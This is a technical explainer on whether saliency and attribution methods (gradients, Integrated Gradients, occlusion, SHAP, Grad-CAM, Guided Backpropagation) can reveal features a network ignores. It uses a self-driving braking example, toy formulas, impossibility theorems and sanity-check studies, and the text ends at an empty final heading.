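# Can saliency methods detect what a model ignores but should attend to?

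## What a saliency map computes and what counts as ignoring something

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, gives each part of a model's input a score for how much that part influenced a given output. For photographs, the parts are pixels or small patches, and the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed one of the first such maps for neural networks that classify images. Since then, people have mostly used the maps to catch a model relying on something it should not, such as a watermark that happened to appear with the right label in the training data. It is less clear whether the maps can also show that a model fails to rely on something it should.

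Suppose a car's neural network turns each camera image into a braking score between 0 and 1, and the car brakes when the score passes 0.5. A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead, but the score is 0.08, the same as it would be without the pedestrian. An engineer draws a saliency map for the braking score, and it highlights the lane markings and a parked van but not the pedestrian.

The fault in this scene is an omission, which means that the model's output does not respond to a feature that matters for the right decision. Identifying an omission requires comparing how the output depends on the feature with how it should depend on it. A standard of relevance, which comes from outside the model, specifies what should affect the output in a given situation. Here the standard is that a person in the car's path should raise the braking score.

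A saliency map can show only how the output depends on the image, because the software computes it from the network and the image alone. The calculation includes no rule that people matter and clouds don't. Most of the dark area in a map of a street is dark for good reason, since a braking model would be worse if it responded to billboards. But a pedestrian and a billboard may both score exactly zero, and the reader has to apply a rule about driving to recognize that the model should have responded to the pedestrian.

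### Four explanations for a dark patch

The simplest explanation for the dark patch over the pedestrian is that the model ignores a relevant feature, which is the omission the engineer was looking for. The person's pixels are in the image, but the score is the same with or without them, so the map correctly leaves them dark.

The model may also use the person without the map showing it. Suppose the score is 0.45 with the person and 0.05 without. The network responds strongly to the person, but the car still does not brake because the score is just below the threshold. An engineer who trusted the dark patch would collect more pictures of pedestrians and leave the threshold unchanged.

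A model can also rely on something being absent. If people in the training footage nearly always crossed at zebra crossings, the network could learn to brake for a person only where there are stripes. The lack of stripes on this road then lowers the braking score, but the missing stripes occupy no pixels, so the map cannot highlight them. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that attribution methods by construction highlight only features that are present in the input. It uses the term "encoded absence" for a unit that is more active because some concept is missing. Google PAIR's interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) includes a small demonstration with classifiers that tell cats from dogs. In one training set, half of the cat pictures carried a watermark. The resulting model mistook many cats without a watermark for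 dogs, but very few of the maps for those mistakes highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. According to a footnote, some of the mistakes may have had nothing to do with the corner, since a model trained this way may simply be worse at recognising cats.

Finally, the person may be missing from the network's input. A van may hide them, the software may crop them out of the image before the network receives it, or an earlier stage of the car's software may discard them. A score of zero is then correct, but the engineer learns nothing from it about how the network treats people. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) formally require that a feature missing from the original input receive no attribution. They call this property "missingness" and show that six existing methods already satisfy it.

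### The formulas

Write $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$, $x$ for the whole image and $S(x)$ for the braking score. The input gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the braking score changes when pixel $i$ gets very slightly brighter while every other pixel stays the same. Simonyan and Vedaldi's group reasoned that a network behaves roughly like a linear model close to a given image, and that the size of a pixel's weight in a linear model is a fair measure of its importance. The method needs little computation because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel.

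A rate of change is not a contribution, however. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments and a formula for the capital they produce after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar does far more good in the second investment. But if someone put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second for only \$10,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these latter figures, and the same product is a saliency method in its own right, gradient times input:

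$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For pixel $i$, it is the amount the score would drop if the pixel were reduced to zero and the score kept changing at its current rate throughout.

Often it does not. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although the whole output is due to $x$. Their remedy is Integrated Gradients:

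$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline, a reference input, often a black image, that stands for "feature absent". The choice of baseline causes problems of its own. The method fades the picture in from the baseline, averages the gradient at pixel $i$ along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel's value. For the function with the flat stretch, this gives 1, the right answer. The scores for all pixels add up to the difference between $S(x)$ and $S(x')$, a property called completeness. A pixel scores zero if the network does not depend on it, but it can also score zero when the network does.

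Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position:

$$S(x) - S(x_{\text{covered}})$$

Occlusion saliency measures how much the model's score drops when one region of the image is hidden. In one example, covering the face of a Pomeranian with a ball made "tennis ball" the most probable label. The result depends on the size of the patch. In Ancona and Öztireli's comparison on a test photograph, only the maps made with larger patches focused on the main subject.

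SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(T)$ the score one would expect on knowing only the features in the subset $T$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|F|-|T|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

The formula averages the change in the score when feature $i$ is revealed, over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice software samples them, and for images it usually treats whole patches as features. Common shortcuts also assume that features are independent, which is false for a pedestrian's torso and legs.

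Grad-CAM works further up in the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image one learned detector responds. With $Z$ the number of cells in a grid,

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

The method weights each detector's grid by how much a stronger response from that detector would raise the score, adds up the weighted grids, and sets every negative cell to zero (the ReLU step). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) discards the negative cells because they probably belong to other categories in the picture. This makes sense for finding the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog. But in the braking scene, if the network mistook a person in a reflective vest for a road sign and lowered its score as a result, Grad-CAM would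 leave the person blank. The grid is also only 14 by 14 cells for two of the networks in the paper, so a distant pedestrian could be smaller than a cell.

These methods can disagree about which features get a zero, as two toy braking scores show. In the first, $S = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, a visible torso ($x_1$) or visible legs ($x_2$) would be enough to make the car brake, and both are present at strength 1. In the second, $S = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the car needs evidence of both a human shape ($x_1 = 1$) and movement towards the lane ($x_2 = 3$). Sundararajan and Taly calculate the Integrated Gradients and Shapley values for the second function, and the other entries follow from the formulas. The baseline is zero throughout.

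| Method | Either is enough: scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Both are needed: scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Every zero in the table belongs to a feature the score uses. Covering only the torso doesn't change the score because the legs are still visible, and vice versa. The Shapley value handles this case correctly, but it can also fail. If a score is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, both features get a Shapley value of zero when both are present. One number per feature cannot represent interactions between features. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for occlusion and the gradient-based methods they study, the attributions of every group of features add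 up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly.

Heat maps of attention weights look much like saliency maps but measure something different. In a transformer, the weights set how much of each position's content passes into the next layer's mixture, and later layers can cancel or disregard that content. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) says attention shows "where signals are routed, not whether they were decisive". The most direct evidence is old and comes from recurrent text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the deeper layers of models that answer questions about images attend to the right region even when the answer is wrong. This is weaker evidence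 on influence, because a wrong answer may still depend on the region. The weights are not irrelevant, however. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of only 0.001 between the structure of attention and the correctness of the answer, but masking the top 30% of image patches cut accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points.

### What the display hides

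Turning the scores into a picture requires several choices that the formulas do not specify, and each choice changes which parts look dark.

Some saliency maps discard the sign of a pixel's effect. The original gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues shows absolute values, so a pixel that lowers the braking score can look as bright as one that raises it. The engineer sees a bright pedestrian and is satisfied, though the pedestrian may be making the car less likely to brake. Ancona and colleagues left this kind of map out of their comparison for that reason, and Hesse and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that keep only the magnitude. Grad-CAM has the opposite problem because it leaves negative regions blank. In colour images, the result also depends on how the map combines the channels. If a pixel scores +0.3 in the red channel and −0.3 in the blue, a map that takes the largest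 magnitude, as Simonyan and colleagues' does, shows 0.3. Shrikumar and Greenside's figures add the channels, which would give zero.

Scaling matters at least as much. Software commonly stretches each map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes this step for Grad-CAM, whose values end up between 0 and 1. Suppose the pedestrian's pixels score 0.02 in two frames. In one frame nothing scores higher, so the pedestrian appears at full brightness. In the other a traffic light scores 0.5, so the pedestrian gets 4% of full brightness, which looks black on most screens, even though the network's response to the pedestrian is the same in both frames. Squaring the gradients, which Google PAIR does in its article to reduce noise, would turn the 4% into 0.16%.

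In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scale their maps to run from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this loses the link between Integrated Gradients and the size of the output, but argue that it does not affect how people perceive the map. That seems fair for their purpose, which is to compare the patterns of different maps. But someone looking for omissions needs to know whether the person changed the score by a meaningful amount, and a map scaled to its own maximum does not show that.

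Cut-offs can hide even more. To measure how much of a map falls on the watermark, Google PAIR count only the highest 0.5% of gradient values as salient, which is about 250 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills a box of 4,000 pixels, so most of the person would be unmarked even if the network responded to nothing else in the scene. Using a common scale across frames and separate colours for positive and negative scores would avoid the worst of these problems, as would printing the actual numbers next to the map.

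### When a dark region could reveal an omission

The engineer can read the dark patch as an omission only if three conditions hold: the feature is present in an input that someone examines, the method correctly measures how much the model depends on it, and someone knows from a source other than the model that it should matter.

Something is present in the input only if it is in the array of numbers that reached the network after any cropping and resizing. Even if the person is easy to see in a recording from another camera, they may be missing from that array.

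Accuracy is harder to establish. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no empirical test that separated a model's errors from those of the attribution method, and Molnar calls the lack of a ground truth for explanations the big issue with all of these methods. If a pedestrian appears dark on the map, the network could have ignored the person or the map could be wrong. Human judgment does not help much, because people favour explanations that match their expectations, as Ancona and colleagues warn. An engineer who is sure the network handles pedestrians is therefore likely to blame the map. Rerunning the network on the same scene without the person would give better evidence than looking at the heat map again.

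A pedestrian clearly should matter to a braking network, but it is harder to know what else should. Even when a map highlights the right object, it doesn't show which property of that object the model used. One of the classifiers in Google PAIR's article relies on the animal's colour, yet its maps highlight the face and body, as a reader would hope. A braking network might similarly respond to a person's outline and ignore the direction they are walking in, and the map would still highlight the person. The article also cites controlled experiments in which saliency maps did not help people find certain spurious cues they had not been told about. Omissions should be even harder to find, because a spurious cue at least produces a bright spot that someone might question. If the network fails to respond to a ball rolling out between two parked cars, and nobody had thought of balls as a reason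 to brake, the ball will look like the rest of a mostly dark map.

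## What an unmarked region proves about the model

If a network's output doesn't depend on a pixel at all, a good saliency method should give that pixel a score of zero, leaving it dark on the saliency map. Sundararajan and colleagues make this a formal requirement for any input variable. The converse doesn't follow, so an engineer who sees that a pedestrian is dark on the map can't conclude from the zero scores that the network ignores the person.

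A bright region proves more about the model than a dark one. If Integrated Gradients, computed exactly, gives a pixel a nonzero score, the output must depend on that pixel somewhere on the path between the baseline and the photograph. But a score of zero does not prove that the output is independent of the pixel along that path.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) overstates the Sensitivity axiom of Integrated Gradients, describing it as ensuring that any feature the model depends on receives a non-zero score. The original axiom guarantees this only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs. A street photograph differs from a black image in nearly every pixel, so the axiom doesn't guarantee a non-zero score for any one of them. The toy score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is a counterexample to the stronger reading, since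 Integrated Gradients gave movement a zero there even though the toy score would drop to 0 without it.

### Saturation

In the other toy score, $S = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the gradient and occlusion both gave zero to the torso and to the legs, yet covering the two together lowers the score from 1 to 0. With both visible, $x_1 + x_2$ is 2, and the score stops rising once the sum reaches 1, so making the torso slightly fainter doesn't change the score.

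A model's output is saturated when it has levelled off and no longer reacts to small changes in the features that produced it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a tiny network to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal both miss the contribution of such features. An engineer testing a network that brakes for a pedestrian could cover each part of the pedestrian's body in turn, see no change in the output each time, and wrongly conclude that the network ignores the pedestrian.

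Integrated Gradients handles this case well because it starts from the baseline. As the torso and legs fade in together, the model's score is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction faded in. The gradient for each feature is 1 until the picture is half faded in and 0 afterward, so each feature gets an average gradient, and therefore an attribution, of 0.5.

Trained networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the score that an image classifier, Inception V4, gives the correct class as a photograph fades in from the baseline. The score rises early and then levels off, so a gradient taken at the full photograph measures only the flat part of the curve. A pedestrian could therefore be dark on a plain gradient map because the network has more than enough evidence of a person.

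Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's remedy, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. That recovers the credit in the saturated example. But their simplest rule gives all the credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ to the smaller input, so they added another rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. In that case, a zero might reflect the network's wiring rather than how the car would behave.

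### Scores that cancel

Integrated Gradients has a blind spot of its own. Suppose a badly trained network brakes for people in grey coats but not for people in black or white ones. Let $x$ be the brightness of the coat, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the braking score be $S = 4x(1-x)$. The pedestrian is wearing white and the baseline is black. The integral is then

$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 (4 - 8\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0$$

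However, the slope at the white coat is −4. If the coat were a fifth darker, at 0.8, the score would be 0.64 and the car would brake. So the network is very sensitive to the coat's brightness, although it has learned a bad response to it. The zero appears because the gradient is positive from black to grey and negative from grey to white, and the two halves cancel.

Covering the coat with a black patch wouldn't help, since the score is also 0 for a black coat. With only one feature and a black baseline, the Shapley value is zero too. The plain gradient gets this example right, although it got the saturated one wrong.

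No method can avoid both mistakes. It would have to be complete, meaning that its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and also give a zero to any feature that has no effect in the neighbourhood of the photograph. These requirements conflict in the saturated example. Where torso and legs are both fully visible, small changes to them leave the output unchanged, so the local rule gives both features a zero, but completeness requires their scores to add up to 1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness and local sensitivity conflict for any baseline and any size of neighbourhood. Dropping the baseline makes the problem worse, because the scores then have to add up to the whole output. For a network that outputs 5 for every image, the method would have to divide 5 points among pixels that have no effect.

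A zero in a saliency map can describe the model's behavior near the photograph or its behavior relative to the baseline, so anyone reading the map needs to know which one the method measures.

### Pixels that match the baseline

Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to any pixel that equals the baseline, no matter what the network does with the pixel, because its formula includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$.

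This matters for a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the baseline is black, the pixels of the person's coat have a value of 0.01, and those of a parked car's headlight have a value of 0.9. If the average gradient is 5 at a coat pixel and 0.5 at a headlight pixel, their scores are 0.05 and 0.45. The network is ten times as sensitive to the coat pixel along this path, but the headlight pixel looks nine times as bright on the map. If the coat were black, its score would be zero.

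*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the method as "blind to the color you use as a baseline" and illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale. The classifier recognises the animal with high confidence, but with a black baseline the map leaves the black parts of its body unmarked. Readers can choose another baseline colour, and the map then leaves pixels of that colour unmarked.

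One defence of this behaviour is that a baseline is supposed to stand for a missing feature, and a map shouldn't highlight missing features. The article notes that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this point. But black can also be the colour of something that is there. The article gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero baseline, the map would give no importance to a blood sugar of zero, even though the patient would be in mortal danger. In night driving, a black image is close to a real picture of an unlit road, and the network may recognise a person by a dark, person-shaped patch against a lit background.

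Other methods have a similar problem. Gradient times input gives zero to any pixel whose value is zero. Occlusion with a black square hardly changes a black coat, which is a reason to use grey or to fill the region with plausible background.

Changing the baseline creates other problems. A white baseline hides white coats and snow. The article also considers a baseline that sets every pixel to the allowed value farthest from its actual one, so that no pixel can match. But that image still contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents absence poorly. A blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail, because smooth areas such as the middle of a plain dark coat look much the same blurred or sharp. With random noise, some pixels match by accident. Averaging over many noise images removes these accidental matches, but the choice of noise still needs to be justified.

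The engineer can run a quick, partial check by computing the map once with a black baseline and once with a white one, since no pixel can equal both. If the pedestrian is unmarked on the first map and marked on the second, the black baseline was probably hiding them. If the pedestrian is unmarked on both, the network may be ignoring them, or the positive and negative gradients may have cancelled along both paths.

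### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2022) proves that every attribution method that is both complete and linear has this problem, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The failures are therefore not confined to hand-picked functions, and a cleverer formula won't avoid them if it is still complete and linear. The affected methods are also in wide use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Integrated Gradients as the most widely used of the methods that follow a path from a baseline.

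Completeness can also be measured relative to the average output over many baselines. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sum of theirs. Both properties seem like basic requirements that attributions add up correctly, and people often cite them as reasons to trust a method.

The theorems treat reading a saliency map as a hypothesis test. The engineer wants to know whether the braking score changes when the feature changes within some range. A test is any rule that takes the attributions and answers yes or no. Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when the score does change, and its specificity is the probability that it answers no when the score doesn't, each taken for the least favourable model. Someone who never looks at the map and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. These add up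 to 1, as they would for any other percentage. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee a larger sum.

Three possible braking scores for the white coat are enough to show the idea of the proof:

$$S_A = 0.5, \qquad S_B = 0.5 + 2x(1-x), \qquad S_C = 0.5 - 2x(1-x)$$

All three networks output 0.5 at both the white coat and the black baseline, so by completeness the coat's attribution is zero in each. If the coat gets a tenth darker, $S_A$ stays at 0.5, $S_B$ rises to 0.68 and $S_C$ falls to 0.32. A rule that uses only the attributions has to treat the three networks alike. If it reports with probability $q$ that a network responds to the change, it is right about each of $S_B$ and $S_C$ with probability $q$ and about $S_A$ with probability $1-q$, which is again the same accuracy as guessing.

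Linearity extends this to networks with many features. Adding a bump like $2x(1-x)$, which is zero at both the photograph and the baseline, to any network changes its behaviour near the photograph but leaves its attributions unchanged, because the bump's own attributions are all zero. The same is true when a feature's attribution isn't zero. If a coat has an attribution of 0.4, the network's output could still rise, fall or stay the same when the coat gets a little darker. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three practical tasks: describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features, and recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision.

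The theorems are worst-case results, so they rule out a guarantee but don't give the share of dark patches that would mislead someone in practice. They also need a class of models rich enough to contain the bumps. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but a linear score doesn't. If $S = wx + b$, Integrated Gradients gives $w(x - x')$, so a zero means that $w$ is zero unless the pixel matches the baseline.

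The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, occlusion or Grad-CAM, because none of them is complete. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient does distinguish a rising output from a falling one, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge. But removing a pedestrian is not a small change, and the saturated example shows that a gradient can reveal little about its effect. Occlusion and Grad-CAM produce misleading zeros for other reasons.

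Bilodeau and colleagues advise posing a precise question about the model and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that test it. If 1% of the plausible ways of altering the pedestrian would change the braking decision, an engineer who tries 300 of these alterations at random has about a 5% chance of finding none that change it. The engineer can calculate that figure without trusting any heat map. Deciding which alterations count as plausible is the hard part.

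### Networks whose correct explanation is known

Worst-case theorems don't establish how often saliency maps fail on ordinary networks. To measure that, researchers need networks whose important inputs they already know.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used tasks in which a short row of numbers feeds into AND, OR and XOR gates (an XOR gate is true when exactly one of its inputs is). Some of the numbers are irrelevant to the answer. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on 21 such datasets and focused on the networks that reached 100% accuracy, about three quarters of the total. They then compared 14 saliency methods by checking whether each one scored the inputs needed for the answer higher than the irrelevant ones.

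No method did this consistently. The table shows averages across the datasets, with each class weighted equally. Feature permutation, the most similar of these methods to occlusion, replaces a value with values from other examples and measures how the output changes.

| Method | Examples with a needed input below an irrelevant one | Informative inputs below an irrelevant one |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 22% |
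| DeepLIFT | 32% | 26% |
| Feature permutation | 35% | 28% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45% | 36% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 39% |
| Attention | 48% | 43% |

Integrated Gradients had the best result of the 14 methods, but an engineer who used its highest-scoring irrelevant input as the cut-off for "ignored" would still have dismissed at least one necessary input in about a quarter of the examples. These figures may overstate the methods' performance, because Schwenke and Atzmueller chose the treatment of negative scores that worked best for each method.

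The test is strict in another way, though, because a single irrelevant input with a high score can spoil an example. The networks may also cause some of the failures. A classifier can get every answer right while its raw output still shifts slightly with an irrelevant input, and a faithful map would show that shift. All the methods had trouble with XOR gates. Schwenke and Atzmueller think such relations are rare in photographs, because seeing a dog doesn't rule out a cat, and this may be why maps of photographs often look sensible. Most methods did worse when every input was necessary than when any one of several was enough, but Grad-CAM had more trouble with the redundant case, which resembles a torso and legs.

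Photographs are harder to control because a network may have many ways to reach the right answer. If a hospital's scans carry a timestamp that correlates with cancer, the network may use the timestamp, the tumour or both. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this ambiguity using photographs of two bird species. They kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so the species doesn't help predict them. They then altered the images whose final label was positive, for instance by adding a watermark or dimming the centre. A network that scores far above 50% on new images must be using the alteration.

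They trained 100 networks this way, using five kinds of alteration, and 70 of them passed 95% accuracy. For these networks nearly all of the map should fall within the region where the alteration can appear. Zhou and colleagues measured the share that did:

$$\text{Attr\%}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $R$ is the region. They tried the plain gradient, a smoothed version of it called SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. None of the five came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. A map of random noise would have put 40% there.

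The detailed results are more worrying than the average. The networks relied more on the alteration as training went on, but only SHAP's maps of watermarks showed this clearly. The trends for other combinations of method and alteration were weak or noisy. No method was reliable for faint alterations, which people most need help finding. The maps were also better at marking a watermark that was present than at marking the empty place that led a network to choose the other class.

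A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the method missed a feature. The map may be dark where it should be bright, or noise elsewhere may have diluted a correct signal. The measure is lenient in one respect, because a method gets full credit for marking any part of the region, even a part the network doesn't use. Still, an engineer who saw a third or more of the map scattered over an uninformative bird could easily misjudge what the network needed.

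Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention weights. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached more than 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these words. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention.

Many papers evaluate saliency methods with an easier test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how quickly the model's output falls. Zhou and colleagues point out that this test, like occlusion, fails when either of two features is enough to produce the output, because whichever one is removed first looks useless. *AttributionLab* (2023) compared scores from such tests with the correct answer, using networks designed so that the relevant pixels are known. In one setting, Integrated Gradients ranked first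 of eight methods both when the test deleted pixels in order of importance and when it inserted them, but seventh when judged against the pixels that mattered. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation with the correct answer was 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion. A high score on these tests is therefore weak support for drawing conclusions from a dark region.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test a saliency method before using it on the real model, by training networks that are guaranteed to use certain known features and checking that the maps highlight them. For the braking network, an engineer could add a small marker with the size and contrast of a distant pedestrian to the training images, scramble the labels so that only the marker predicts when to brake, and check whether the trained network's saliency map highlights it. If it doesn't, the method's failure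 to highlight a real pedestrian is poor evidence that the braking network ignores the pedestrian.

A dry run, however, tests the method on a different network from the one in the car, and even retraining the same network can change which features it relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be true to each individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. If two features are interchangeable, retraining with a new random seed reverses their order half of the time. The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68%. It mainly covers tabular data and the overall importance of each column, so the percentage may not carry over to camera images. But torsos and legs nearly always appear together, so one training run may produce a network that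 relies on torsos and the next a network that relies on legs. Even a correct zero for the legs would apply only to the network the engineer examined, and could change with the next software update.

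## Sanity checks: does the map depend on the model at all?

To find an omission, an engineer needs a saliency map that would look different if the network treated the pedestrian differently. Some popular methods don't meet even the much weaker requirement that the map should change when an untrained network replaces the trained one. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks that test this by randomizing either the network's weights or its training labels and then redrawing the map.

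### The two tests

Adebayo and colleagues replace a network's weights, which hold what it has learned from its training data, with random numbers. They start with the top layer, which produces the class scores, and work down until the whole network is random, redrawing the map for the same photograph after each layer. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, this takes 17 steps. In a variant of the test, they randomize each layer on its own and leave the others as they were, which shows which layers the map depends on.

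The label test compares the saliency maps of two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other trained from scratch on the same images with their labels shuffled. The second network trains until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It can do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If the two networks' maps look alike, the maps can't be explaining anything about the relation between images and labels.

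Spearman rank correlation, one of the similarity measures, shows how closely two maps agree on the ranking of pixels. The researchers compute it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and another measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. Unrelated maps score close to zero on all of these measures. When the researchers compared input-gradient maps with random noise, every average was within 0.002 of zero.

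### Which maps changed

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient times input | Object stays visible, signs change | Object stays visible, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map stays the same | Map changes but still marks most of the object |

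Guided Backpropagation works like the input gradient, except that it discards negative values at every ReLU unit on the way back through the network. Its maps are crisp and look convincing. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies them by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods failed the sanity checks. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. The Guided Backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the one they got with completely random weights.

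Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input pass the test depends on how their maps are displayed. When the maps kept their signs, the rank correlation for Inception v3 fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The shape of a bird was still visible after several more randomization steps when the maps showed absolute values. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, count this against the original test, because it fails Integrated Gradients after discarding the signs that the method provides.

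The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values. In an untrained network the gradients are about equally large everywhere, so with a black baseline the bright parts of the photograph are also bright on the map. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients. The image dominated the result, especially when most of the image was black.

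Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication by the input from Integrated Gradients. With Inception, the maps then looked random from the third randomized layer onward, and their structural similarity to the original was little more than half that of the usual version. For a text classifier, both versions changed quickly. Each word's score is a sum of many scores, and the researchers think the multiplier's effect largely cancels in that sum. They advise drawing the map both with and without the multiplication.

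### A map that traces edges

An edge detector is an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those of Guided Backpropagation. It can even mark the parts of an object that seem relevant to the class, so someone who expects the network to recognize a bird will see the bird's outline and take it as confirmation.

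They attribute the resemblance to how convolutional networks work, and illustrate this with a network that has a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU step and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same across a plain coat, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. The pattern changes where the coat meets the road, so the outline stands out even when the filter is random. They suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks but don't prove it.

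In the braking scene, the score was 0.08 with or without the pedestrian. A map that traces edges would still outline the pedestrian. The engineer would wrongly conclude that the network had detected the pedestrian, and might adjust the braking threshold when the network needed retraining.

Guided Backpropagation can do this even in a network simple enough to check by hand. Let $h$ be the strength of the pedestrian's pixels, and suppose one unit adds it to the braking score while another subtracts it:

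$$S = 0.08 + \mathrm{ReLU}(h) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$$

The score is 0.08 whatever $h$ is. For a visible pedestrian, the input gradient is correctly $1 - 1 = 0$. Guided Backpropagation discards the $-1$ and gives 1, so the pedestrian appears bright on the map. The terms are unlikely to cancel so exactly in a trained network, but the example shows that a bright region on a Guided Backpropagation map doesn't guarantee that the output depends on that region, whereas one on an Integrated Gradients map does.

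A map that traces edges can also make it look as if the network ignored something it actually used. A person in a dark coat on an unlit road has hardly any visible edges, so the map could fail to highlight them even if the network was braking for them.

### Does the task decide the result?

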